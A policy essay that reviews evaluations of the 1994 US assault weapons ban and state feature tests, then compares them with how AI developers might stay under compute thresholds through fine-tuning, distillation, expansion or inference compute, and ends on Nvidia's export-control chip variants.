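Equivalence clauses, capability tests and company rules all try to correct what critics see as the main fault of the 1994 act, which is that gun makers could comply by changing a few fittings. The act is a serious warning to anyone drafting a proxy definition if redesigned guns replaced banned ones in crime, but a weaker one if gun violence continued for other reasons.

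The act required the attorney general to study its effects and report within 30 months, presumably because Congress would have to decide whether to renew the ban before it lapsed in 2004. Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper produced the first evaluation in 1997 for the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington. Koper and colleagues updated it in 2004, using some data from as late as 2003.

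### How the evaluators tested the ban

Koper and colleagues reasoned that the ban could reduce violence only if it made the guns and magazines scarcer, criminals used them less as a result, and attacks then left fewer people shot or fewer wounds in each victim. They would not credit the ban with any fall in shootings unless criminals were also using the banned items less. This was sensible, because gun homicides fell by about 38 percent between 1994 and 1999 while drug markets, policing, imprisonment and the economy were also changing.

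Gun prices came from a national price guide, and magazine prices came from the advertisements of eleven distributors. Production figures came from manufacturers' reports to ATF. Crime data came from ATF's records of guns that police had asked it to trace, and from the records of police departments and crime laboratories in several cities.

They also followed guns the ban did not cover, to see how the market would probably have changed without the ban. They compared assault pistols (assault weapons that are handguns, such as the TEC-9) with cheap small pistols that are also popular with criminals, and assault rifles with rifles from Ruger, Remington and Marlin.

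Guns that police recover are an imperfect guide to guns used in violence, because at most a quarter come from violent crimes or reports of shots fired. Most come from arrests for illegally having or carrying a gun. The evaluators looked at violent crimes separately where they had enough cases.

### Buyers accepted the new rifles but not the new pistols

The ban's first effect was to put more assault weapons into circulation. While Congress debated the bill in 1994, speculators drove prices up by as much as 50 percent, and manufacturers made more than twice as many assault weapons as in an average year between 1989 and 1993. Any that left the factory before 13 September were exempt. By early 1996 the oversupply had brought prices most of the way back down. Other bans may have the same effect. RAND, a research organization that reviews studies of gun laws, reports limited evidence in *Growing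 Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) that sales and prices rise before a ban takes effect.

After September 1994, the makers could sell only redesigned versions to the public, so their output is a fair measure of how well the redesigns sold.

| Change in US production | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-15-type rifles | +81% | −51% | +156% |
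| Ruger, Remington and Marlin rifles | +15% | +13% | −16% |
| All rifles | +22% | +8% | +18% |
| Assault pistols | +69% | −80% | −35% |
| Cheap small pistols | +47% | −66% | −22% |
| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |

Rifle output fell 51 percent and then rose 156 percent, which left it about 25 percent above its level just before the ban. Companies made more AR-15-type rifles in 1999 than in 1994, the year of the pre-ban rush. Pistol output fell to about 13 percent of its earlier level, and Intratec, which made the best-known redesign, the AB-10, went out of business after 1999.

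Koper and colleagues inferred that rifle buyers, who mostly hunt or shoot at targets, were content with a rifle that had fewer military features, while buyers of assault pistols were harder to satisfy. Prices support this inference. The banned pistols held their value through the 1990s while the cheap pistols lost 13 percent of theirs between 1994 and 1999, so people were still willing to pay for the originals. Rifle prices rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995 but were back to normal a year later.

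But the pistol figures probably overstate how much buyers disliked the redesign. Output of cheap small pistols, which weren't banned, fell by two thirds over the same years, most likely because crime was falling and fewer people wanted a handgun. The rifle figures are approximate too, since they cover everything the AR-15 makers produced. ATF doesn't break rifle production down by model. Some of the recovery may have come from the 1998 import rule, which removed competing foreign rifles that accepted military magazines.

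The same features test affected Colt's rifles and Intratec's pistols differently. Colt's customers hardly noticed losing a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor, but many of Intratec's customers seem to have cared about losing a barrel shroud and a threaded barrel. As one would expect of any proxy definition, the test had more effect where the listed features mattered to buyers.

### Assault weapons became rarer in crime

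Assault weapons were never common in crime. They made up about 2 percent of crime guns before the ban, on average across 38 sources, and Koper and colleagues found no credible general estimate above 8 percent. Most were pistols, which outnumbered rifles three to one among the assault weapons police reported to ATF in 1992 and 1993.

Nationally, assault weapons fell from 5.4 percent of the guns that ATF traced in 1992–93 to 1.6 percent in 2001–02, but much of that drop may come from a change in police habits. Police used to request traces on only some of the guns they seized, and they were more likely to request one for an assault weapon. Suppose a department seizes 100 guns a year, including two assault weapons, and traces 20 of them, including one of the two. Assault weapons are then 5 percent of its traces. If the department starts tracing every gun, they drop to 2 percent, even though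 it is seizing the same mix of guns. Trace requests grew more than fivefold between 1991 and 2002, so this distortion was a real problem.

To avoid this problem, Koper and colleagues looked at years when the total number of traces fell slightly. Between 1994 and 1995, all traces fell by 6 percent and traces of assault weapons fell by 19 percent. In both 1999 and 2000, all traces fell by 2 to 3 percent and traces of assault weapons fell by 11 percent. So assault weapons were probably becoming less common, though by less than the national percentages suggest.

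The local records are better evidence because most of them cover every gun that police recovered. They also allow a rough count of the redesigned guns.

| Place and guns counted | Banned models before the ban | Banned models after | Redesigned models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, all recovered guns | 1.88% | 1.25% | 0.08% |
| Miami-Dade, all recovered guns | 2.53% | 1.71% | 0.07% |
| St. Louis, all recovered guns | 1.33% | 0.91% | 0.10% |
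| Boston, all recovered guns | 2.16% | 0.60% | 0.27% |
| Milwaukee, murder investigations | 5.91% | 4.91% | 1.13% |
| Anchorage area, serious crimes | 3.57% | 2.13% | None counted |

The share of crime guns that were banned models fell in every city studied. The declines ranged from 17 percent in Milwaukee to 72 percent in Boston, and were about a third in the three cities with the most data. The Milwaukee and Anchorage samples included only 28 and 24 assault weapons in total, and Boston's figures compare 1991–93 with 2000–02, by which time Massachusetts had its own stricter law.

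Almost all of the decline was in pistols. In Miami-Dade, the pistols' share of crime guns fell by 40 percent, while the share of AR-15-type rifles rose by 37 percent (43 rifles in four years, then 72 in six). The rifles' share rose slightly in St. Louis and fell in Baltimore. The criminal market seems to have followed the legal one, although rifles were so rare in these records that each percentage is based on only a few dozen guns.

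One source, a national survey of state prisoners, shows an increase instead of a decline. The share of violent gun offenders who said they had carried or used an assault weapon in their crime rose from 2 percent in 1991 to nearly 7 percent in 1997. But the 1997 survey defined the term more broadly, and its respondents had been in prison for almost six years on average, so many were describing crimes from before the ban.

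Redesigned guns offset little of the fall. Across the six places, police recovered 864 guns of the banned models after the ban and 62 redesigned guns, so redesigns were about one in fifteen of the combined total. The true share was higher, because some redesigned rifles, such as the Colt Sporter, kept the name of the banned version and were counted as banned models. As a rough upper limit, redesigned guns would have made up about a fifth of the total in the three largest data sets (Baltimore, Miami-Dade and St. Louis) if every AR-15-type rifle recovered there after the ban had been a redesign. The rest were mostly assault weapons from before the ban.

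### Magazines stayed common

Criminals used large-capacity magazines far more than assault weapons. Before the ban, 14 to 26 percent of crime guns had one, depending on the place. Most of these guns were ordinary pistols that the gun provisions did not cover, so the magazine limit was the part of the act most likely to reduce injuries.

It had no clear effect for years:

- **Milwaukee:** the share of guns in murder investigations that had a large magazine rose from 21 percent before the ban to 32 percent in 1995–98.
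- **Baltimore:** the share among all recovered guns stayed near 14 percent for several years and fell to about 10 percent in 2002–03, but among guns from violent crimes it did not fall at all.
- **Anchorage area:** large magazines fell from 26 to 22 percent of handguns, a difference that could easily be chance.
- **Louisville:** the share was 24 percent in 1996–2000, with no earlier figures to compare.

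Magazines made before the ban explain most of this. About 25 million were already in the country, and importers added 4.7 million from 1995 to 2000, including 3.7 million in 1999 alone. By the end of 2000, ATF had approved the import of 47 million. Importers had to certify that their magazines were made before the ban, but American officials had little means of checking when a foreign factory had made them.

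Magazines were also cheap. Before the ban, a TEC-9 cost about $260 in a shop, while distributors advertised its 30-round magazines for an average of $16.50. Handgun magazine prices more than doubled between 1993 and 1995 and were still about 80 percent above their old level in 1998, but someone who could afford the pistol could usually afford the magazine. Rifle magazine prices had returned to their old level by 1998, partly because army surplus magazines fit the AR-15.

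The ban's ten-round limit on magazines worked as Congress intended for new magazines. Manufacturers found no way around it, and new magazines for civilians held ten rounds or fewer, but the exemption for magazines made before the ban defeated the limit.

### Why gun violence did not clearly fall

Roth and Koper's first study found that gun murders in 1995 were about 7 percent below the expected trend. They could not tell whether the difference was due to chance, and they found no fall in victims per incident or wounds per victim, where a ban on these weapons should have had its effect. Koper later discounted the 7 percent estimate because it rested partly on the false assumption that criminals were using fewer large magazines. About 2.9 percent of violent gun crimes killed someone in 1992–93, and almost the same share did in 2001–02.

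Assault weapons were rarely used in crime, which limits what any version of the ban could have achieved. Koper and colleagues tentatively estimated the effect for 2002, when police recorded about 358,000 gun murders, robberies and assaults. If assault weapons would have been used in 2 percent of those crimes without the ban and were actually used in 1.2 percent, the ban kept them out of almost 2,900 crimes. But the calculation assumes that the offenders still committed those crimes with other guns, so the ban would have reduced harm only in attacks where the other gun did less damage.

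There is some evidence that limiting magazine size would reduce gunshot injuries. Murder victims in Milwaukee who were shot with large-magazine guns had an average of 3.2 wounds, against 2.1 for other victims. The best evidence on the ten-round limit comes from a study of handgun attacks in Jersey City from 1992 to 1996, which found that only about 2.5 percent of incidents involved more than ten shots, and that these accounted for 4.7 percent of gunshot victims. Koper and colleagues estimate that eliminating both assault weapons and large magazines could have reduced the number of gunshot victims by at most about 5 percent, and consider even that optimistic. The estimate is based on six incidents in one city, and nobody knows whether the shooters had large magazines or reloaded.

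These figures suggest that a perfect ban, with no old guns, old magazines or redesigns, might have cut gunshot injuries by a few percent. The actual ban achieved less, mostly, according to the data, because it exempted old guns and magazines. In Baltimore, assault weapons and their redesigned versions fell from 1.88 to 1.33 percent of recovered guns, with banned models making up 1.25 percentage points of the remainder and redesigned ones 0.08. A definition that covered every redesign would have removed about 6 percent of the remaining guns in this group, or perhaps a fifth if many redesigned rifles were misclassified. Confiscating the old guns would have removed nearly all the rest. For magazines, which mattered more, the exemption explains essentially all of the ban's failure.

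Koper's later work supports this reading. His 2013 review of the ban used figures that the Washington Post had compiled from Virginia police. Guns with large magazines made up 13 to 16 percent of the guns recovered there in the ban's first years, about 9 percent by 2004, and about 20 percent by 2010, after the ban had ended. This fits the idea that the stock of old magazines was finally running down when Congress let the law expire, but the figures cover only one state, and the trend could have other causes.

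These findings make the definition look better than its reputation, at least for crime in the 1990s. Its weakness would probably have mattered more over time, as some exempt guns broke or stayed locked up with collectors while companies kept selling more redesigned rifles. In a 2018 study, Koper and his co-authors found that the assault weapons used in crime were by then mainly rifles, the type that makers had found easiest to redesign. They also found that the share of crime guns that were high-capacity semiautomatics had grown by 33 to 112 percent, depending on the place, since the ban expired. According to the Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Bans on Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines*, a briefing on state laws, the same study found that assault weapons accounted for 13 to 16 percent of gun murders of police from 2003 to 2014. The 2004 evaluation had put the figure at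 7 to 9 percent for 1992–94.

In 2004 Koper and colleagues concluded that the effects of a renewed ban were likely to be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". Because the law left tens of millions of the banned items in circulation, this was closer to a finding that ten years was too short to judge its effects than to a finding that the ban failed, which is how some advocates and opponents have read it.

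### Mass shootings

The rarity argument is much weaker for mass shootings. Among 15 attacks between 1984 and 1993 in which at least six people died or at least twelve were wounded, the attackers in six used assault weapons or other semiautomatics with large magazines. Those six attacks averaged 29 victims, compared with 13 for the other nine. A law that does little about ordinary gun crime could therefore still affect mass shootings, and most research since 2004 has looked for that effect.

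Charles DiMaggio and colleagues published the best-known study in a trauma surgery journal in 2019. They used public lists to identify 44 mass shootings between 1981 and 2017, which killed 501 people, and compared the years of the ban with the years before and after. Adjusting for the general upward trend, they found about nine fewer mass-shooting deaths per 10,000 gun homicides during the ban. By another measure, mass-shooting deaths were 70 percent less likely in those years.

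A 2021 study by Lori Post and colleagues used similar methods, looking for breaks in the trend when the ban began and ended. It estimated that a continued ban would have prevented 30 public mass shootings with 339 deaths. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, cites the study in *339 gun deaths from mass public shootings*, along with a newer estimate that a continued ban would have prevented 38 shootings between 2005 and 2022.

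All of these estimates can only compare one period with another, because the federal ban applied everywhere at once, so they count whatever else changed in 1994 or 2004 as an effect of the ban. Mass shootings are also so rare that a single attack, such as the one in Las Vegas that killed 58 people, can shift a decade's death total. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argues that these small numbers make all research on mass shootings of doubtful value.

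The timing also makes it hard to see how the law could have cut mass-shooting deaths by 70 percent almost immediately. Large magazines remained common in crime through the late 1990s, and AR-15-type rifles were selling better in 1999 than before the ban. One possible explanation is that mass shooters often buy their weapons new and legally, so a ban on new sales would affect them sooner than street criminals who buy used guns, but the studies don't test this. The ban did not stop every mass shooting with assault weapons, and the Vermont briefing lists the Columbine High School shooting of April 1999 as one of them.

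Comparing states avoids part of the problem, because only some have bans. A 2021 study by the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a policy research center in New York, compared states on several kinds of gun law. It found that bans on large magazines showed promise in reducing the number of victims, but that bans on assault weapons did not seem to affect how often mass public shootings happen. A 2019 study by Louis Klarevas and colleagues also supports magazine limits. It covered 69 shootings from 1990 to 2017 in which at least six people died, and found that the rate of such attacks per person was more than twice as high in states without a magazine ban. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because states that pass such laws differ from other states in many other ways.

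RAND's review is the broadest assessment and grades the evidence for each type of law. Its fifth and last scheduled edition, published in January (RAND 2026), covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. NRA-ILA quotes RAND as finding "inconclusive" evidence on assault weapon bans and mass shootings, and "limited" evidence that magazine bans reduce mass shootings and deaths. Limited is RAND's lowest grade for an effect it thinks may be real. An inconclusive grade means that good studies are too few or disagree. It is not evidence that a law does nothing, though NRA-ILA presents RAND's findings as proof that the bans lack support.

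RAND had reached much the same view earlier. When the third edition appeared, RAND economist Rosanna Smart told Governing that bans on high-capacity magazines were the only policy for which RAND had found even limited evidence of fewer mass public shootings. The evidence is therefore somewhat better for the 1994 act's limit on magazine capacity than for its test that counted a gun's features, though it is not strong for either. RAND also warns that researchers define "mass shooting" in different ways and get inconsistent estimates as a result.

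### Stricter state definitions

Several states have since tried to fix the features test by lowering the count to one. The Vermont briefing sorts the laws that states had enacted by late 2025:

| Definition | Where |
|---|---|
| One listed feature is enough | California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island, Washington, District of Columbia |
| Two listed features needed | Delaware, Hawaii (pistols only), Maryland, Massachusetts |
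| Named models and their copies only | New Jersey |

Most of the states with a features test also ban some guns by name. All limit magazines to ten rounds except Delaware, which allows 17. Rhode Island's ban took effect on 1 July 2026, according to The Smoking Gun, an Everytown website, and Virginia has enacted a similar law.

A one-feature test blocks the redesign that kept rifles legal under the 1994 ban. Colt's Match Target kept its pistol grip, and under California's or New York's law that one feature makes a centerfire rifle with a detachable magazine an assault weapon. To sell an AR-15-type rifle there, a maker has to give up either the grip or the detachable magazine, and companies have found ways to do each.

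California adopted its one-feature test in 1999. The test applied to rifles with detachable magazines. Under state regulations, a magazine was not detachable if the owner needed a tool to remove it, and a bullet counted as a tool. Makers responded with the "bullet button", a recessed magazine release that the owner pressed with the tip of a cartridge. The rifle could keep its pistol grip, folding stock and flash suppressor, and an owner with a cartridge at hand could change magazines almost as fast as before. The legislature ended this exemption in 2016 by treating a magazine as fixed only if the owner has to take the action apart to remove it. Accessory companies then sold devices that release the magazine when the owner partly opens the rifle.

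The other approach is the "featureless" rifle, which keeps an ordinary detachable magazine but has none of the listed features. It usually has either a grip with a fin that keeps the thumb from wrapping around or a one-piece stock like a hunting rifle's. Makers sold such rifles in California, and in New York after that state reduced the number of features that made a rifle an assault weapon from two to one in 2013. They fire the same cartridges at the same speed as the versions with a pistol grip.

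Avoidance continued under the stricter test, but rifle owners gave up more. Buyers lost a bayonet mount in 1994, while under the one-feature laws they lose either some control of the rifle or some speed in reloading. The 2016 California rule makes reloading considerably slower. If Diaz is right that grips and magazines make these guns so deadly, the redesigned rifles should be somewhat less dangerous than Colt's Match Target was.

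Nobody seems to have measured whether a one-feature test works better than a two-feature test. Studies of state laws generally put all assault weapon bans in one group, and police records seldom list a gun's features. Guns also cross state lines, a problem Koper and colleagues raised about the state bans that came before 1994, for which researchers had failed to find effects. It applies equally to California and New York today. Everytown reports that police in cities recovered 27 percent more assault weapons in 2024 than in 2020, but the figure isn't broken down by how states define those weapons.

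The Supreme Court may rule on whether these laws are constitutional before anyone evaluates their effects. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) reports that the justices seemed closely divided at the 2 December hearing.

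## How an AI model can stay below a compute threshold

When California tightened its features test, rifle makers had to give up something their customers wanted, and they tried to give up as little as possible. An AI developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has a similar problem. Every training operation counts equally toward the threshold, so the developer has to improve its model in ways the law doesn't count.

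Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ordinary techniques that can supply it:

- fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model
- reuse, mainly distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs
- expansion, or building a larger model around a smaller trained one
- inference compute, by letting the finished model do more calculation for each answer

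All four are lawful, and developers use them anyway to save money or improve their products. The estimates of how much compute each one saves are rough because researchers designed most of the underlying experiments for other purposes.

Suppose a company wants a model that would take 3×10^26 operations to train directly, which is three times California's threshold. If distillation cuts the requirement tenfold, the company needs only 3×10^25. California's law then doesn't cover the model, but it is still three times over the EU's line of 10^25. The other estimates give these results for the same model:

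| Technique | Estimated saving | Operations left to count | California (10^26) | EU (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation or other reuse, best case | 10 times less | 3×10^25 | Below | Above |
| Distillation, as measured in one set of experiments | 60% less | 1.2×10^26 | Above | Above |
| Expansion, low estimate | 20% less | 2.4×10^26 | Above | Above |
| Expansion, high estimate | 76% less | 7.2×10^25 | Below | Above |
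| 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | About 100 times less | 3×10^24 | Below | Below |

The table omits fine-tuning because it doesn't reduce the total number of operations. It moves some of them to a later stage, and a law can account for that by counting the operations in every stage. The three methods in the table are harder to catch because they avoid some operations entirely.

### Fine-tuning

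A developer could train a model with 9×10^25 operations, just under the usual American threshold of 10^26, and then train it on more general text with another 5×10^25. The result would be close to a model trained with 1.4×10^26 operations in a single run, although neither run exceeds the threshold. The 2023 executive order did not specify whether the second run counted toward the total.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They started from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, in which loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Chance alone moved the loss by about 1 percent, so they asked how much extra compute would lower it by 2 percent, enough to be fairly sure that the improvement was real:

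(1 + extra compute)^(−0.15) = 0.98

The calculated figure is 14.4 percent, which the paper rounds up. At this point a researcher could detect an improvement, but a model might become more dangerous well before or well after it. The paper itself cites a method that greatly improved a language model with between 0.1 and 1 percent of its original compute. It exempts small amounts for practical reasons. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, and at the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

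Legislators have since gone further than the proposal. The state laws count later training of any size, as well as "other material modifications", a phrase from Counsel Stack's copy of California's statute. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words. The model in the example would therefore count as having used 1.4×10^26 operations, and splitting its training into two runs would not keep it below the threshold.

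The wording is less clear when one company modifies another company's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. If Qwen's original training compute counts, fine-tuning it for customer service could make Airbnb a frontier developer. Otherwise, a company such as Cursor, which sells AI coding software, could fine-tune a near-frontier model and face little oversight. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could calculate the total. Curl would count the original compute but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business.

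Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whatever a company does to its own model after the main pre-training run counts as part of the same model, so the company can't restart the compute count by giving an improved version a new name. A different company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That is more than twice the 15 percent line, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

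The one-third rule leaves a gap. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9×10^24 operations, and another trains it further with 2.9×10^24. The total, 1.19×10^25, is over the EU threshold. But the first company's model was below the threshold at release, and the second company normally has no duties because it added only 32 percent. If the second company had used 3.1×10^24 operations, or 34 percent, it would have been responsible for the modified model and would have had to count both companies' operations. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still act in a case like the first.

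### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces answers, and a smaller "student" model trains to reproduce them. The student needs less compute because it learns from answers the teacher has already produced.

The tenfold saving is a best case. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on the small size of students such as TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and assume that a model ten times smaller needs roughly ten times less compute. But a small student doesn't always match its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos also plot results from a set of distillation experiments in which the best students needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary models of the same quality. That 2.5-fold saving would leave the example model above both thresholds.

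Researchers have measured larger savings for AI agents that learn by trial and error. In one study, agents that learned from experienced ones matched agents trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. In another, reusing an earlier agent's training cut the compute needed to match that agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to beat it by a factor of only 2 to 5. If the same holds for language models, distillation helps companies catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

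Somebody also has to train the teacher. If the company in the example trained its own with 3×10^26 operations, it would spend more in total than if it sold the teacher itself, and it would become a frontier developer as soon as it began the teacher's run. It could keep the teacher in-house and sell the student without the transparency report that a frontier model requires, but that is a small benefit. Distillation is a better way to avoid the threshold for a company that uses someone else's model as the teacher. The leading developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their products' outputs, but a company can also use a model that its maker has released for download.

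The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own training compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, the student in the example would cost about $21 million to train, so the act would have covered it.

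Even so, a developer could have found ways around the clause. The teacher had to be a frontier model, which under the original act meant more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. At the same price, a teacher trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would cost about $84 million, so neither it nor its students would have counted as frontier models. The act also defined distillation as supervised learning that gives a smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A company could have argued that its student was noticeably weaker, that it was no smaller, or that it was trained with reinforcement learning instead.

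The distillation clause never took effect. Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Her memorandum criticized the bill in general, saying that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copied California's definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the distillation clause was dropped along with the rest of the old definition.

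Neither California's definition nor the FRONTIER Act's mentions distillation. Both count modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a student model is a new model, so a court probably wouldn't add the teacher's operations. Curl thinks California's officials may need to count them, but admits that a developer or regulator often couldn't find out how many there were.

The European Commission's method of counting compute for AI-written training data mostly favors developers. If a company trains a "student" model on non-public text written by a "teacher" model, the student's total includes the operations used to generate that text, even for drafts the company threw away, but not the operations used to train the teacher. A teacher with 400 billion parameters uses about 8×10^11 operations to write one token, so a trillion tokens of private training text would add 8×10^23 operations to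 the student's total. Training that teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6×10^25 operations, about 45 times as many. Public text written by AI adds nothing to the count, because developers often can't tell it from other public text.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggested two stricter rules before the Commission published its guidelines. A law could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The lower thresholds would also cover students whose teachers were below the original threshold. At the end of 2024 fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24, so regulators could have handled that many. But the number would probably grow quickly, because Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size costs less than a million dollars, and six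 people developed Orca, one of the distilled models that Pistillo and Villalobos cite.

### Expansion

A developer can expand a small trained model by copying its parameters into part of a larger one, adding new parameters, and continuing training. Estimates of the compute this saves, compared with training the larger model from scratch, range from about 20 to 76 percent, depending on the method and the model. One method saved 76 percent on an image model but 39 percent on BERT, an early language model from Google. These models are tiny by current standards, and the savings might not hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

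The company in the example would need to cut its compute by more than two thirds to get below 10^26, and only the most optimistic figures in the range are that high. None would get it below the EU threshold.

Most of the laws would count both the small model's training and the later work. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. Under California's law, enlarging a model and training it again is presumably a "material modification". The FRONTIER Act is less clear because it counts compute spent on a "substantial modification", which the U.S. House bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. A developer could argue that enlarging an unreleased model does not qualify. The bill requires an official at the Commerce Department to write detailed criteria within 180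 days of enactment, which might resolve this.

Even a perfect count would include only the operations that the developer performed, so if expansion produces the same model with half the compute, the count would correctly be half as large. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the American threshold to 5×10^25 for expanded models, or to 2×10^25 to be cautious. Regulators would then need a separate threshold for each technique, and would have to revise it whenever the technique improved.

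### Inference compute

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each question. The model might write out its reasoning at length, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos report that, on one mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts improved a model's score about as much as using five times more training compute.

By one estimate, a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can cut training compute about a hundredfold with no loss of performance. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

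Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that gives somewhat smaller savings:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × extra orders of inference compute

If a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute, that is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 6×10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, the company in the example could train with 3×10^25 operations and make up the difference with about 27 times more inference compute. To get under the EU line as well, it would need around 150 times more inference compute.

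The method has limits. Ord notes that many ways of using extra inference compute stop helping after a while, so a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Developers have been raising this limit, and OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much inference compute as its smallest reasoning model used. Another limit is that extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

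Cost is the other limit, because a developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. At Heim and Koessler's price, cutting training from 3×10^26 to 3×10^25 operations saves about $189 million. If an ordinary answer costs one cent to compute, 27 times as much inference adds 26 cents to each answer, which uses up the saving after about 730 million answers. The busiest chatbots handle that many in a day or two. Pistillo and Villalobos think the expense may make this technique less worrying than it appears from the numbers.

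The expense matters much less to someone with a single dangerous task. A user can spend heavily on one hard question, and Ord expects people to do that before anyone can afford it for everything. The user then determines how capable the model is, after the developer has finished training it and the training compute has been counted.

Neither the state laws nor the EU guidelines count the computation used to run a model after training. The closest provision was in the original New York act, which required developers to test whether someone could misuse a frontier model by running it with more computational resources. That requirement applied only to models already above the threshold, and the 2026 version doesn't list it among the subjects a safety framework must cover. Ord thinks that counting inference in the threshold would change the kind of rule it is, because the law would then regulate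 uses as well as models. He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models further trained to make good use of extra inference, but expects that to make the line less clear.

Developers can also use inference during training. A model that thinks for longer can write better training material, and the next model learns from it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It searched ahead through thousands of positions, trained its network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the process with the better network. The Commission counts the compute that produces private training data, so this technique would raise a model's total in the EU. California's statute doesn't mention such data, and it is unclear whether the compute used to produce it is part of the "original training run".

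### Whether developers have done this to avoid a law

All the leading developers fine-tune their models, and most distill them and sell models that reason at length. These practices are not evidence that developers are avoiding regulation, because they would do the same without any law. No AI company has shown its motive as plainly as Intratec did when it named a pistol the AB-10, for "after ban", and no well-documented case is known of a developer keeping a model under a compute threshold to escape the duties that apply above it.

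The closest candidate is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly used just under 10^26 operations. But it was probably not very close to the threshold, because at Heim and Koessler's price, its reported training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars would buy only about half that many operations.

The timing doesn't suggest avoidance either. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, after Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump had rescinded the executive order, and seven months before California enacted SB 53. Developers had faced a possible reporting duty at 10^26 while the order was in force, but by the release date no American law imposed duties on developers at that figure. Sonnet was also Anthropic's mid-sized model, meant for heavy use, so the company had good reason to keep it cheap to run. Anthropic later proposed a federal threshold ten times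 lower, which would be odd for a company trying to stay under 10^26.

OpenAI's deep research tool, based on o3, may be the best example of a product that falls outside a compute threshold. Ord thinks it may well outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations, even though it is technically below that threshold. OpenAI built it to do long research tasks, and staying under the threshold was probably incidental. Commercial reasons also explain GPT-5's relatively low training compute.

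Large developers also have little to gain from staying below a threshold. By keeping one more model below the American threshold, OpenAI or xAI would avoid only the transparency report on that model, and New York accepts that report as part of the "system card" that these companies usually publish anyway. The EU's duties are heavier, yet Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, several months after the EU adopted the AI Act.

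If developers were avoiding the threshold, models would probably cluster just below it. Outsiders would have trouble seeing such a cluster because they have to estimate most models' compute, and regulators might have trouble too. The Commission accepts a developer's own estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent, so a company that used 1.17×10^25 operations could in good faith report 9×10^24.

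### Chips that Nvidia built to a number

The best-documented case of a company designing to an AI-related limit concerns hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a license to export a chip to China if it met two conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on
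- a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In early 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, cutting the link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 for the Chinese version, the H800. The H800 kept the full processing speed for the kinds of arithmetic that AI training uses.

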